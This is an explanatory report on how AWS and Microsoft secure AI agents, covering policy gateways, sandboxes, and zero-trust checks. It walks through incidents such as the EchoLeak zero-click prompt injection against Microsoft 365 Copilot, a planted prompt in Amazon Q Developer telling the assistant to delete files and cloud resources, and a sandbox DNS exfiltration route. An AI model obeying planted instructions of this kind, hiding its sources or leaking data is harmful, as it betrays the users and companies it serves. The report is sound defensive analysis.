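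A separate AWS design measures earned autonomy with a score from 0 to 100, based on an agent's last 50 actions. Accuracy counts for 25%, safety, consistency and compliance for 20% each, and efficiency for 15%. An agent with no points for safety and full marks for everything else would score 80, which is presumably why the design also has rules outside the score. Under these rules, companies should promote agents slowly and demote them immediately, and a single unauthorised tool call in adversarial tests blocks a release. Fifty actions is also a short record, since an agent that makes a mistake in 1% of its actions has about a 60% chance of completing 50 without one (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605).

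### The parts of the security box

Amazon's main product for this is Bedrock AgentCore, a set of services for building and running agents. According to S&P Global (2026), AgentCore became generally available in October 2025, and its policy feature was in preview in January 2026. AWS has since made that feature available.

AgentCore runs agents in small virtual machines that use Firecracker, Amazon's open-source software for isolating programs. Each virtual machine has its own kernel, the core of an operating system, and the processor's hardware helps keep the machines apart. Ordinary containers share one kernel, so a flaw in it can expose all of them. AWS has also *formally verified* key parts of Firecracker, which means proving mathematically that they meet a written specification.

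AgentCore gives each agent its own identity, stores its credentials and records which user asked for each of the agent's actions. This record helps with the confused deputy problem and lets investigators tell the user's actions from the agent's.

Amazon routes tool calls through a gateway, and Google does something similar. The gateway checks who is making the call and can inspect its details, such as the amount of a refund. Companies write the rules in Cedar, an open-source language Amazon designed for specifying who may do what. Cedar has no loops and keeps no record of earlier requests, so each check is quick and deterministic.

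AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* explains that once a customer attaches a policy to a gateway, the gateway blocks every call that no rule permits. This default protects only customers who have attached a policy and send their agents' tool calls through the gateway.

The last part is logging. AWS says agents should not be able to edit their logs, just as employees should not be able to edit audit records. AgentCore can record tool calls, sessions and changes in an agent's internal state. Amazon also offers guardrail classifiers, but treats them as an addition to the external rules.

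### One policy, step by step

One policy in AWS's article on Cedar governs an online retailer's customer-service agent. It permits a bulk discount when a Platinum customer orders at least 50 items, unless the order includes limited-edition or seasonal products. Suppose a Platinum customer asks the agent for a discount on 60 saucepans.

1. The agent asks the gateway which tools it can use. The gateway leaves out any tool that the policies would always forbid, so the model never learns that it exists. The discount tool stays on the list, because some requests for it could succeed.
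2. The model calls the discount tool and supplies the quantity, 60, and the product type.
3. The gateway combines this call with the customer's identity. The customer's tier comes from a signed login token, which the model cannot change.
4. Cedar starts from "deny" and looks for a rule that permits the request. The tier is Platinum, the quantity is at least 50 and the product is not on the excluded list, so the rule applies. Cedar also checks for any rule that forbids the request, since a prohibition always overrides a permission.
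5. The gateway passes the call to the discount tool. If Cedar had refused, the call would have stopped at the gateway.
6. If the company also uses rules that depend on earlier actions, the policy engine adds the result to the session's history. It records a completed action as a "response" and a denied one as an "error".

The same rule gives different answers when the details change.

| Tier, from the login token | Quantity, from the model | Product, from the model | Decision |
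|---|---|---|---|
| Platinum | 60 | Saucepans | Allow |
| Gold | 60 | Saucepans | Deny |
| Platinum | 60 | Limited-edition saucepans | Deny |
| Platinum | 60, though the customer ordered 30 | Saucepans | Allow |

AWS points out that the rule in the last row rejects quantities outside the permitted range even if the model makes them up. However, the rule cannot detect a false quantity within that range. A customer who deceived the model into reporting 60 items could get the discount on 30, unless the discount tool looked up the order itself. Another policy in the article forbids refunds more than 90 days after purchase, but takes the order date from the same kind of input. A company should therefore check whether the model supplies each attribute in a rule.

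Cedar also cannot express a rule about a sequence of actions. Companies often want such rules, for example to stop an agent from contacting outsiders after it has read confidential data (InfoQ, 2026). Amazon created a second language, Dogwood, to express them. AWS's *Temporal policies* gives the example of an agent that may sell shares only if someone approved the same sale within the past hour. The engine compares the stock and number of shares in the request with those in the approval, so the agent cannot use approval for a small sale to make a large one.

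Dogwood rules can also limit how often an agent does something, but only within one session. The calling application supplies the session's identifier, and a new session starts a new count. AWS acknowledges this weakness. Such a limit might have stopped the accounting agent that ran up a bill of about $50,000, if its loop stayed in one session. A company that wants a firm limit on total spending needs to set it somewhere that a new session cannot reset.

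Customers can run these rules in a log-only mode to see what the rules would block before enforcing them. An auditor should check which mode is active, because a rule in log-only mode blocks nothing. AWS publishes basic metrics for these rules by default, such as how long each check took, but customers have to turn on tracing to get a record of each request.

### What a proof covers

Amazon's software can check a Cedar policy before anyone uses it by turning the policy into a formula and testing whether any possible request would satisfy it. In one of AWS's examples, a policy permits refunds for customers whose tier is both Gold and Platinum. No customer can have both, so the policy never permits anything. The author presumably meant "or". Another policy permits discounts on orders of 100 or more and also on orders below 100, so it permits discounts on every order.

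The analysis also covers interactions between rules. In AWS's example, one rule permits refunds below $100 for Gold customers and another forbids refunds below $500 for the same customers. The prohibition overrides the permission, so the permission has no effect. The software can report the conflict, but it cannot determine whether the author entered a wrong amount, reversed a comparison sign or should have deleted one of the rules.

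The analysis is perhaps most useful for checking edits. In a third example, an author changes a ban on discounts for limited-edition products so that it applies only to orders of more than 200. The analysis shows that the new version is more permissive, although the extra condition makes it look stricter. An order for 73 limited-edition items, which the old version blocked, now goes through. Ordinary testing would reveal this only if someone happened to try such an order.

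These proofs either establish that no request within the model of the system can break the written rule or produce a counterexample. They do not establish that the rule meets the company's needs, that the company has thought of every necessary rule, or that the facts in a request are true. They also do not cover actions that bypass the gateway.

Translation adds another place for mistakes. Amazon lets customers describe a policy in plain English and has a language model write the Cedar version. The analysis catches references to tools that do not exist and rules that contradict themselves. But if the model wrote "at least 5" where the customer had said "at least 50", the rule would be valid and consistent, and only someone who read it would notice the error.

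### The December 2026 announcements

At its annual conference on 1 December 2026, Amazon grouped its agent controls under the name Trust in Depth. HeadTopics' *AWS, AI 에이전트 통제 기술 '트러스트 인 디스' 공개* lists four parts: limiting an agent's access, identifying which agent acted, bounding its actions, and observing it. These largely match the earlier principles, including the idea that agents should gain autonomy as evidence accumulates.

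Three products carry out parts of this plan:

- **IAM for Agents** extends Amazon's system for managing identities and access. Inside IT's *AWS will KI-Agenten von der Leine lassen* says that it gives each agent an identity that others can verify cryptographically, so that the agent does not have to borrow an employee's permissions.
- **AWS Greenlight** drafts rules for agents, checks them and enforces them.
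- **AWS Assurance** automatically collects evidence for audits.

Greenlight is available in preview. HeadTopics gives no availability status for the other two, so a customer should confirm they are available before counting them as controls. Assurance could save auditors a lot of work, especially if it collects records of refused attacks as well as saved settings.

Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (2026) reports that Greenlight denies agents access to all tools and network destinations until a team approves them. A language model then drafts policies from the company's procedures, security standards and records of past tool calls. The software flags conflicts and shows which recorded calls a new rule would have blocked. Once the team approves the rules, Greenlight sends them to the AgentCore gateway or to Strands Box, a sandbox for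 agents.

The preview of blocked calls should help teams find rules that would disrupt legitimate work. Learning rules from past behaviour is riskier, because if an agent has routinely read files it did not need, a rule based on its logs could authorise that access. A team that has to review a long list of proposed rules may also start approving them without thinking, a risk AWS warns about when people approve actions.

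Strands Box extends the rules to an agent's commands, code and network traffic. According to Help Net Security's *Strands Box* (2026), it is a developer preview that runs only on Macs with Apple chips. It can keep real passwords away from the agent by giving it a placeholder and inserting the real one as a request leaves. However, if a user grants the agent direct access to a file, the policy engine does not detect the agent reading it, so a rule against contacting outsiders after reading customer data would not take effect for that file. Marc Brooker of AWS also acknowledges that the sandbox relies on a lot of complex code, and that a bug in it could let an agent bypass the policy.

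Matt Garman, Amazon's chief executive for cloud computing, argued for Greenlight by saying that a 0.1% error rate over 1,000 loops gives a success rate of about 35%, as quoted in ITWeb's *AWS creates gateway to 'trust' AI agents*. Goldstuck, in *AWS re:Invent*, puts the figure at around 37%, which is closer, since 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.368. To have a 99% chance of completing 1,000 steps without an error, an agent could make only about one error in 100,000 steps.

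The calculation assumes that errors are independent, that every step is equally risky and that one error ruins the whole task. Real errors often cluster, for example when an agent misunderstands a request at the start. At the same average error rate, more tasks then finish without any error, because the errors are concentrated in fewer tasks. Agents can also notice and correct some mistakes.

Greenlight can only help with errors that break a rule. Suppose it catches nine errors in ten and the agent then finds the right action every time. The error rate falls to 0.01%, and the chance of a flawless run rises to about 90% (0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.905). If the agent cannot find the right action, the rule prevents harm but leaves the task unfinished. Delta Air Lines, which plans to use Greenlight for rebooking passengers, could write a rule that keeps a family on the same flight, but it would be harder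 to write one that picks the flight the family would prefer.

ITWeb also reports Garman's claim that the logic leaves no way for an agent to break a specified rule. His colleague Shawn Bice is more careful in Computertrends' *AWS Greenlight staví matematické zábrany kolem agentů s umělou inteligencí*, where he says that a proof covers only the policies and system the customer has specified and modelled. He calls Greenlight one tool among several and says customers are responsible for choosing the right rules.

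Wheatley (2026), in *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control*, writes that companies will need to test each rule only once. That may be reasonable for a rule's logic, as long as the rule and the model of the system stay the same. Testing each rule once does not replace the repeated tests of the whole agent that AWS recommended to NIST. The companies that Amazon named at the launch mostly described plans, so there is little evidence yet of how Greenlight performs in daily use.

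### Two tests of Amazon's practice

In July 2025, an attacker got malicious code into an official release of Amazon Q Developer, a coding assistant extension for the Visual Studio Code editor. According to Amazon's security bulletin, the extension's automated build system had an access token with broader permissions than it needed, and the attacker used it to add code to the extension's public repository. Amazon then shipped that code in version 1.84.0.

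The code included a prompt telling the assistant to delete files and cloud resources. Amazon found that a syntax error had stopped the code from running and reported no changes to customers' systems. The company revoked the credentials, removed the code and released version 1.85.0.

The controls that failed were least privilege for the token and review of the code before release. Both are ordinary security practices in Amazon's first two principles. The attacker's mistake prevented the damage, so the outcome is not evidence that the controls worked. A cloud gateway might not have helped, because the assistant ran on developers' own computers and could issue commands there. Strands Box fits that problem better, but Amazon released it more than a year later.

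The other case tests the security box itself. AgentCore's Code Interpreter runs programs for agents, for example to analyse a spreadsheet. Amazon advertised its sandbox mode as having "complete isolation with no external access". BeyondTrust's *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Code Interpreter’s ‘Sandbox’ mode allows DNS queries* (2026) reports that programs in this mode could still look up internet domain names. The security firm's researchers used these lookups to send commands in and data out. Network isolation failed, but the researchers did not break the separation between virtual machines, and they praised Amazon for using Firecracker.

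The possible harm depended on what the interpreter could access. Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Flaw in AWS Bedrock Code Interpreter Raises Alarms* notes that the default role in AgentCore's starter toolkit could include read access to all of an account's storage buckets and full access to its stored secrets. A customer who kept that role would have had both weak network isolation and far too much access. BeyondTrust used made-up data in its demonstration and reported no real victims.

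Amazon took seven and a half months to settle on a fix:

- 1 September 2025: BeyondTrust reported the flaw, and Amazon reproduced it within days.
- 1 November 2025: Amazon deployed a fix, which it later withdrew.
- 23 December 2025: Amazon said that it would change the documentation instead.
- 16 March 2026: BeyondTrust published its findings.
- 15 April 2026: Amazon closed the route.

Amazon said publicly that the service was operating as expected. The sandbox needed to look up names to reach Amazon's storage service, and customers who wanted complete isolation could choose another mode that required more configuration. Relying on that mode made customers responsible for a protection that Amazon had advertised as part of the simpler one. Amazon had given the flaw a severity score of 7.5 out of 10, which is hard to reconcile with calling the behaviour expected. haitmg.pl, a security practitioner's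 blog, reports that Unit 42, the research team at Palo Alto Networks, published a similar finding on 7 April 2026. The eventual fix gave sandbox customers the protection without requiring them to change modes.

Amazon disclosed another flaw in the same product that July. According to AWS's *CVE-2026-16796* (2026), a function for installing software packages in versions of the AgentCore Python toolkit before 1.18.1 did not properly separate package names from command options, so a logged-in user might have been able to run commands inside the sandbox. Developers can fully correct this mistake in ordinary code, unlike prompt injection. Until a customer updated the toolkit, the possible damage depended on the sandbox's isolation, which Amazon had repaired three months earlier, and on the permissions the customer had given the sandbox.

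## Microsoft's Zero Trust for AI

Microsoft built its AI guidance on *zero trust*, an approach to security that is older than today's language models. Company networks used to trust most users and devices that were already inside, so an intruder who got past the perimeter could often move around freely. Zero trust removes that presumption. Microsoft calls it a strategy, not a product or service, and bases it on three principles:

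- **Verify explicitly:** check every request for access, wherever it comes from.
- **Use least privilege:** limit access to what each task needs.
- **Assume breach:** design each system as if an attacker had already got into part of it.

In March 2026, Microsoft's *New tools and guidance* applied these principles to AI. Verification covers an agent's behaviour as well as its identity. Least privilege covers access to models, prompts and plugins as well as data. Assuming breach means building systems that can withstand prompt injection and data poisoning, and that stop an attacker from moving to other systems.

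For the assistant that answers a supplier's email, the mail service would check both the assistant and the employee it is working for. The assistant could open only one mailbox, and its designers would expect some email to deceive it eventually.

Amazon's principles for agents lead to much the same design, but Microsoft puts more emphasis on settings that software can check automatically. Microsoft also has a well-documented history of failing to follow these principles.

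### The theft of US officials' email

In May and June 2023, a hacking group with ties to the Chinese government got into the Microsoft mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 individuals, including the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China. It downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), by a panel of US officials and outside experts, explains how this happened:

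1. The group had a *signing key* that Microsoft created in 2016. Microsoft uses such keys to sign tokens, which tell its other services that a user has signed in. With the key, the group could make its own tokens.
2. Microsoft had meant to retire the key in March 2021. It was still replacing the keys for consumer accounts by hand, and it stopped doing so that year after a major outage linked to the process. It had no alert for keys that were too old.
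3. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts. A flaw in how Microsoft's software checked tokens meant that it opened business and government mailboxes too.
4. Microsoft did not notice the intrusion. The State Department did, because its staff had written their own alert for unusual entries in a log of mailbox access. Microsoft provided that log only with a premium licence.

Microsoft broke all three zero-trust principles. The email service accepted a genuine signature without checking whether the key was valid for that account. One key could open almost any mailbox in the service. Microsoft was unprepared for a stolen key, even though, as the Board notes, the security industry had linked the same group to attacks on Google in 2009 and on the security company RSA in 2011.

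Customers with cheaper licences could not have set up the State Department's alert because they did not have the log it used. The Board recommended that all cloud providers supply a minimum level of audit logging by default and at no extra charge. It also called for changes to the US government's programme for authorising cloud services.

The Board concluded that the theft was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was "inadequate". Other cloud providers had controls that Microsoft lacked. The Board also criticised Microsoft's public statements. In September 2023, the company wrote that the group had most probably found the key in a crash dump, a copy of a program's memory saved when the program fails. Microsoft soon realised that it had no evidence that any crash dump contained the key, but it corrected the statement only in March 2024, after repeated questions from the Board.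 Until then, customers were judging their own risk using a guess that they had reason to believe was a finding. When the Board finished its review, Microsoft still did not know how the group had obtained the key.

### What the Secure Future Initiative measures

In response, Microsoft expanded its Secure Future Initiative (SFI), a company-wide security programme. THE Journal's *Microsoft Announces Host of Security Advancements* (2025) reports Microsoft's estimate that the work had taken the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers for 11 months. Thurrott's *Microsoft Delivers an SFI Progress Report* was sceptical of Microsoft's claims about the programme's size, because the company had not halted development of its main products, which it had done for a security drive 22 years earlier. The Board had made the milder suggestion that Microsoft's leaders consider prioritising security improvements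 over new features.

The main figures in Microsoft's latest progress report, *Securing our future* (July 2026), mostly measure coverage, meaning how widely the company has applied a control.

| Control | Coverage | What the figure leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-in that resists phishing | 99.97% of user and device pairs | Forged tokens, which skip the sign-in |
| Removing public access to resources | More than 732,000 resources | How many others should lose public access |
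| Isolating credentials across system boundaries | 98.7% | Which systems make up the other 1.3% |
| Blocking unapproved sources of software packages | 83% of build pipelines | What the other 17% can download |

Coverage is worth measuring because a control that protects only half of a company's systems leaves the rest exposed. But even a small gap can matter. If Microsoft had a million user and device pairs, a gap of 0.03% would be 300 of them, and the 2023 theft involved a single key. Isolating credentials seems most relevant to what failed in 2023, when a consumer key worked on business accounts. The package figure concerns poisoned packages like the one in Mandiant's investigation.

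One figure does measure performance, that of an AI system Microsoft built to look for combinations of weaknesses in its cloud services. Microsoft's engineers confirmed more than 90% of the system's findings, so it raises few false alarms, but the figure doesn't show how many weaknesses it misses. None of these figures measures how quickly Microsoft would notice an intruder, and in 2023 a customer noticed one before Microsoft did.

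Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) says that three objectives have reached their target, three are nearly complete and twelve have made significant progress. The previous report, from November 2025, had 28 objectives, according to Microsoft's *Operationalizing security*. If there are still 28, ten are in none of those groups.

### The tools for customers

Microsoft offers customers a workshop, an automated assessment, a reference architecture and a set of articles.

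The Zero Trust Workshop is a planning exercise. A company works through tasks in several areas, or *pillars*, such as identity, devices and data, and finishes with a plan for the next 12 to 24 months. When Microsoft added an AI pillar in March 2026, it announced that the workshop as a whole covered 700 controls in 116 groups. Microsoft listed 56 tasks under AI that month, most of which involve setting up a particular Microsoft product.

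Microsoft rates only two of the 56 as high effort. One is moving existing programs that behave like agents to a new type of identity made for agents. The other is setting up a gateway for AI traffic, which can limit how heavily an application uses a model.

In June, Microsoft's *Advance Zero Trust for AI* added a software development pillar, called DevSecOps, with 15 groups and 91 tasks. Four of the tasks deal directly with AI-assisted development, covering rules for AI-generated code, a list of permitted AI tools, data protection, and the supply chain for machine-learning systems. The same update added guidance on agents' memory to the AI pillar.

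The Zero Trust Assessment is software that tests a customer's settings and activity records. It covered identity, devices, data and networks in March, and Microsoft added AI, security operations and infrastructure in June. Microsoft draws the tests from industry standards, its own internal baselines and its experience with customers. The code is open source, so customers can see what each test checks, which makes the assessment easier to verify than Google's questionnaire.

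The reference architecture shows where controls belong in an AI system and how they work together. Each of the ten articles, five from March and five from June, recommends measures for one problem, such as least privilege for agents or the safety of their memory. Customers still have to turn this advice into settings.

### What three of the checks look at

The assessment has seven AI checks, and Microsoft describes each one. Several cover accountability, including whether each agent has a technical owner and a *sponsor*, the person who decides when the company no longer needs the agent. Others relate more directly to attacks.

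One check tests whether people must sign in before using an agent. If they don't have to, anyone who finds a leaked link could use the agent's access to company data. The platform that runs the agent enforces the sign-in, but the assessment cannot inspect that platform, so it searches the last 30 days of logs from Entra, Microsoft's identity service. The best evidence is an entry in which the agent obtained access on behalf of a real user, though a user's direct sign-in also counts. If the assessment finds neither, it cannot confirm the protection, and someone has to inspect the agent. Even hundreds of proper sign-ins do not rule out a link that works without signing in, because callers who bypass Entra do not appear in its logs.

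Another check looks at whether the customer has written a Conditional Access policy, a rule about when Entra grants access, that refuses high-risk agents. Entra raises an agent's risk level if, for example, the agent tries to reach unfamiliar resources, repeatedly fails to gain access or suddenly signs in far more often. Without the policy, Entra only records the higher risk and keeps issuing tokens to the agent.

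Microsoft says that Entra by default allows every token request from an agent unless the customer has a policy against it, whereas Amazon's gateway denies requests by default once it has a policy. Entra applies its policies deterministically, but the risk level that triggers a refusal is an estimate. That estimate might miss an attack in which a deceived assistant sends a file it often reads to a supplier it often writes to, because nothing about that would look unusual.

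The third example, Microsoft's *Configure Prompt Shield for AI Traffic Inspection*, is a workshop task that explains how to screen prompts for injection as they cross the network to a model. An administrator has to write a policy that sets which traffic to inspect, tell the software how to find the prompt within that traffic and link the policy to a security profile. Finally, the administrator has to choose which users the policy covers, or it will apply to no one.

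Prompt Shield already recognises the formats of Azure OpenAI, OpenAI and Anthropic. Microsoft's *Extend Prompt Shield to Custom Enterprise LLM Endpoints* warns that Prompt Shield does not inspect traffic to a company's own AI services until an administrator describes their formats. It inspects traffic between users and models, so it may also miss an email that the email assistant fetches on its own server.

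### What a configuration check can establish

A configuration check can show whether a setting is on and whom it covers, which can be enough to prevent a disaster. An automatic check for old keys could have flagged the 2016 signing key two years before the theft. But it would not have found the flaw that let a consumer key open government mailboxes, because that flaw was in the software's logic, not in a setting. Similarly, a check can confirm that Prompt Shield covers every employee, but it can't show whether the tool will stop a future attack.

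Microsoft's workshop task *Configure AI Red Teaming Agent in Foundry* warns that security teams often assume their filters work. The task sets up a tool that attacks an agent automatically, for instance by trying to make it use data outside its authorised scope. The tool records each successful prompt, the agent's response and how serious the failure was.

Microsoft's *Establish Red Teaming Requirement for New Agent Deployments* requires an agent to pass a scan before deployment. It recommends more thorough tests for an agent that can move money than for one that answers common questions. A passed scan is better evidence that an agent is secure than a setting is, but it covers only the attacks the tool can generate. The customer also has to decide what counts as a pass, and a low bar would let a vulnerable agent through.

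The assessment mainly covers Microsoft products, which Microsoft lists as Entra, Intune (device management), Azure networks and Purview (data protection). If an agent runs on another company's platform, the sign-in check can use only the information about it that appears in Entra. The check on whether someone holds each AI administration role also covers only Entra, so it can miss administrators in other systems, including Microsoft's own Purview and Defender.

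Prompt Shield can also screen traffic to other companies' models, and a separate Microsoft product, Defender for Cloud, looks for misconfigured AI systems on Amazon's and Google's clouds. A company with agents on several clouds would need to combine these results, since an assessment that finds no problems might cover only some of its agents.

### Layers against indirect prompt injection

Microsoft's *Defend against indirect prompt injection attacks* tells designers to expect some attacks to succeed. Microsoft (2025) describes the layers of defence the company itself uses, and separates probabilistic defences, which make an attack less likely to work, from deterministic ones, which guarantee that a particular attack will fail.

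| Layer | What it does | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Marking untrusted text | Helps the model tell outside text from its instructions | Probabilistic |
| Screening classifier | Looks for planted instructions before the model acts on them | Probabilistic |
| Permissions and data labels | Keep chosen files away from the model | Deterministic |
| Blocking known exits | Stops data from leaving by routes that attackers have used | Deterministic |
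| Tracking information flow | Limits what untrusted data can influence | Deterministic |
| User consent | Makes a person approve an action | Not labelled |

Microsoft's method for marking text is called Spotlighting, and it has three versions. The application can put random markers around the outside text, insert a special character between its words, or encode it in a form the model can decode. In each version, the developer's instructions tell the model not to obey anything in that text. With the second version, the supplier's email might reach the model with carets between its words. This makes the boundary much easier to see, but the model still has to follow the instructions. Microsoft says developers who use Foundry, its platform for building AI applications, have to enable Spotlighting in their own projects.

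Microsoft trained its screening classifier, Prompt Shields, on known attacks in several languages. When it detects an attack, the application has to block the prompt or take some other action, so a developer who ignores the warning gets no protection. Microsoft gives no detection rate for Prompt Shields, but it ran a public contest in which more than 800 people tried to get past various defences, and it released over 370,000 of their prompts. Outsiders can test a defence with these prompts, which contestants adapted to beat the defences they faced.

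Microsoft added one of the deterministic layers because Johann Rehberger, an outside researcher, reported that planted instructions could leak a user's data through an image's web address. Google also warns about this route. Microsoft blocked it and some similar routes, such as certain untrusted links. These blocks work even if an attacker has completely deceived the model.

The guarantee covers only the routes that Microsoft has identified. Data can also leak through a tool that can write to a public website. Microsoft also describes a *covert channel*, in which an attacker who can see whether the assistant used a tool learns the answer to one yes-or-no question. The 2025 data-leak flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot tested how complete the blocks were.

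A system that tracks information flow labels each piece of data, for example as coming from outside the company, and passes the label on to anything derived from it. Ordinary software checks the labels before the agent acts, so the system does not depend on a list of exits. If the supplier's email contained a hidden instruction to forward a contract, the agent's request to forward the contract would carry the email's label, and a rule could block the request no matter how persuasive the instruction was. Willison and Bista's rule about dropping a model's privileges has a similar effect.

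Such rules can also interfere with legitimate work. The employee wants the assistant to act on the supplier's email, so a rule that blocked every action influenced by outside text would make the assistant useless for this job. Someone has to decide which actions outside text may influence. In July 2025, Microsoft presented FIDES, its system for tracking information flow, as research and not as part of its products. In its article for customers, Microsoft recommends the technique along with measures such as a second model that audits the agent's work, and warns that these measures can slow an agent down or block harmless actions.

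Microsoft relies on user consent where the other layers leave some risk. In Outlook, for example, Copilot can draft an email, but the user has to send it. Software can enforce this step deterministically, but users are much less certain to spot a problem, because they may approve drafts by reflex. If a planted instruction changed a bank account number in the draft, this step would protect only a user who noticed the change.

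## The 2025 data-leak flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an AI assistant that works inside Outlook, Word, Teams and Microsoft's other office software. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs, part of the security firm Aim Security, found that an outsider could make Copilot leak a user's company data by sending that user an email. The user did not have to open the email or click on anything. Aim named the flaw, officially CVE-2025-32711, EchoLeak. The attack got past several of Microsoft's layers of defence, including deterministic ones.

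- **January 2025:** Aim reported the flaw to Microsoft.
- **April 2025:** Microsoft attempted a first fix.
- **May 2025:** Microsoft found further problems related to the flaw and finished the fix on its own servers.
- **11 June 2025:** Microsoft published its advisory, and Aim released its research.

Aim's co-founder, Adir Gruss, said five months was very long for a fix of this kind (Goldman, 2025, *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*). He attributed the delay partly to the flaw's novelty, since it took time to involve the right teams at Microsoft and explain the problem to them.

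GCVE (2025), a public vulnerability database, lists two severity scores for the flaw. Microsoft gave it 9.3 out of 10, which counts as critical, and the US government's vulnerability database gave it 7.5. Both scores are based on the attacker needing no account and no help from the user. Microsoft's score is higher because Microsoft also counted effects beyond Copilot and some ability to alter data.

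Microsoft said the flaw had not affected any customers, and Aim knew of no victims. Microsoft's statement to Goldman did not explain how the company had checked. Microsoft can check this much better than its customers can, but they have to trust its answer.

### How outside email met private files

Copilot uses *retrieval-augmented generation*, which means it searches for material relevant to a question and adds what it finds to the model's prompt. It can search the user's mailbox, stored files, Teams chats and the company's internal sites. Only employees can ask Copilot questions, but anyone can email them, and Copilot searches those emails too.

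If an employee asks about a project's budget, Copilot might retrieve an internal spreadsheet, a Teams conversation and a stranger's email, and put all three into one prompt. In Aim's attack, the email contained instructions to pick out the most sensitive information in the prompt and put it into a web address in the reply. Anything in the prompt could leak, including earlier messages in the employee's chat with Copilot.

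*Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) calls this an "LLM scope violation", in which untrusted input makes a model use trusted data without the user's consent. This is a confused deputy problem. Copilot opened only files the employee was allowed to open, so the ordinary access controls worked, but it used that access on behalf of an attacker.

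The employee had to ask Copilot something that would bring up the email, but this was not much of an obstacle because Aim's test email appeared in response to questions on various topics.

### The safeguards that failed

The attack had to pass these safeguards in order:

| Safeguard | What Microsoft meant it to stop | How it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Injection classifier | Planted instructions reaching the model | It took the email for ordinary correspondence |
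| Link filter | Links in a reply that could carry data to an outside site | It did not recognise every way of writing a link |
| The same filter, applied to images | Images with data in their addresses, which a browser loads without a click | It missed the same variants |
| List of approved image sources | The browser requesting images from any other site | A Microsoft service on the list passed requests on to outside sites |
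| Source references | Documents influencing a reply without the user's knowledge | Copilot followed an instruction not to mention the email |

If the image filter had worked, the attacker would still have had a link, but the user would have had to click it. The approved list nearly stopped the attack. The first forwarding service that Aim found on it worked only if the user accepted an invitation to an unfamiliar site, but Aim then found one in Teams that required no user action.

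The classifier made a mistake typical of classifiers, while the filter and the list were ordinary software that failed the same way every time. Microsoft had approved whole domains without excluding a service that would fetch pages from elsewhere, much as the company in Mandiant's test had approved all of GitHub. A tester could have found this problem without attacking the model, by checking whether any site on the list forwarded requests.

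### Which layer could have held

Willison (2025) attributes leaks of this kind to a combination of private data, malicious text and a way to send data out. Removing any one of the three would prevent the theft, so EchoLeak could have been stopped in several places.

Gruss considers the mixing of trusted and untrusted data the basic design flaw. Microsoft's Spotlighting marks outside text, but a deceived model can still follow instructions in that text. A system like FIDES, which tracks where data came from, would be stronger because it could block outside web addresses in any reply that drew on both a stranger's email and internal files.

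Limiting what Copilot retrieves would act at an earlier stage of the attack. In *EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral (2025) argue that the attack would fail by design if Copilot never used email from unknown outsiders to answer questions about internal projects. Yet in their summary table, they mark a similar measure, using only internal sources by default, as failing to stop a zero-click leak. They based their case study on public information and ran no experiments, so they tested neither claim.

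The two verdicts may apply to different situations. If an employee asks about an internal budget, the rule keeps the stranger's email out of the prompt, and the attack cannot begin. But an employee who wants help replying to a supplier has to let Copilot read the supplier's email. If the conversation already contains private files, the email and the files end up together despite the rule. To keep them apart, Copilot would have to handle the email in a separate conversation, which would make it less useful for drafting a reply that depends on those files.

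Blocking the routes by which data could leave was probably the least disruptive fix. Preventing Copilot's replies from loading outside images, either directly or through another service, would have stopped the automatic leak even if the model had followed all of the attacker's instructions. Removing outside links as well would have stopped the version that needed a click, but Copilot could then no longer link to useful web pages. However, new features can add new routes. Limiting retrieval reduces Copilot's usefulness more, but it doesn't depend on identifying every route.

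### What Microsoft changed

Microsoft has published little about its fix. The advisory describes the flaw in one sentence, and Microsoft told Goldman it was adding further layers of defence without naming them. Reddy and Gujral write that Copilot now strips embedded images and the type of link used in the attack from incoming outside content. They also mention reports that Microsoft added options to stop Copilot from using outside communications in some situations.

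Stripping links and images makes it harder to get data out. The reported options would act closer to the cause by limiting retrieval, but they protect only the customers who have them switched on. In its July 2025 account of its defences, Microsoft does not mention EchoLeak, but says that it also looks for variants of reported flaws and addresses the general class. Customers could not tell from this whether Microsoft had closed off the whole class or only the routes that Aim had reported.

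### A confidentiality fault with no attacker

In early 2026, a different Copilot control failed without anyone attacking it. Companies can put a *sensitivity label* such as "Confidential" on an email and write a *data loss prevention* policy that stops Copilot from processing anything with that label. Microsoft lists such policies among its deterministic defences against prompt injection. Copilot Chat summarised some labelled emails despite these policies.

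According to Office 365 IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026), customers first reported the problem on 21 January, Microsoft acknowledged it in a service advisory on 3 February, and Microsoft was rolling out a fix by 10 February. Intelligibberish's *Microsoft Copilot Was Reading 'Confidential' Emails for a Month* (2026) reports that Microsoft publicly confirmed the fault on 18 February and said it had deployed the fix worldwide.

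Microsoft attributed the fault to a "code issue" that let Copilot pick up labelled items in the Sent Items and Drafts folders. Inboxes were not affected, but TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* points out that sent replies presumably contained the incoming messages they answered. According to TechInformed, public copies of Microsoft's notices do not include the defect's start date, the number of organisations affected or the number of emails Copilot processed. The January date is therefore only the latest the defect could have begun.

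Microsoft said nobody saw information they were not already authorised to see. That makes the fault much less serious than a leak to an outsider, but it does not resolve the customers' complaint, because they had set the policy to keep certain text away from the AI regardless of who was asking. While the fault lasted, a successful prompt injection could also have reached more of their confidential text.

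A configuration check would have missed the fault, because the policy was on and correctly written, but a simple test would have caught it. The Office 365 IT Pros article describes sending a labelled message about an invented project and then asking Copilot about it. The fix had arrived by then, and Copilot replied that it had found a reference but could not disclose the contents. The article notes that sent mail seems an obvious place for Microsoft to have tested the policy before release. Customers can run the same test after each update, provided that they try more than one folder.

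### Later leaks

Researchers have since found several more ways to get data out of Copilot.

| Disclosure | How the instructions arrived | How the data could leave |
|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak, June 2025 | Email | Image request through Teams |
| SearchLeak, June 2026 | A link that the user clicked | Image request through Bing |
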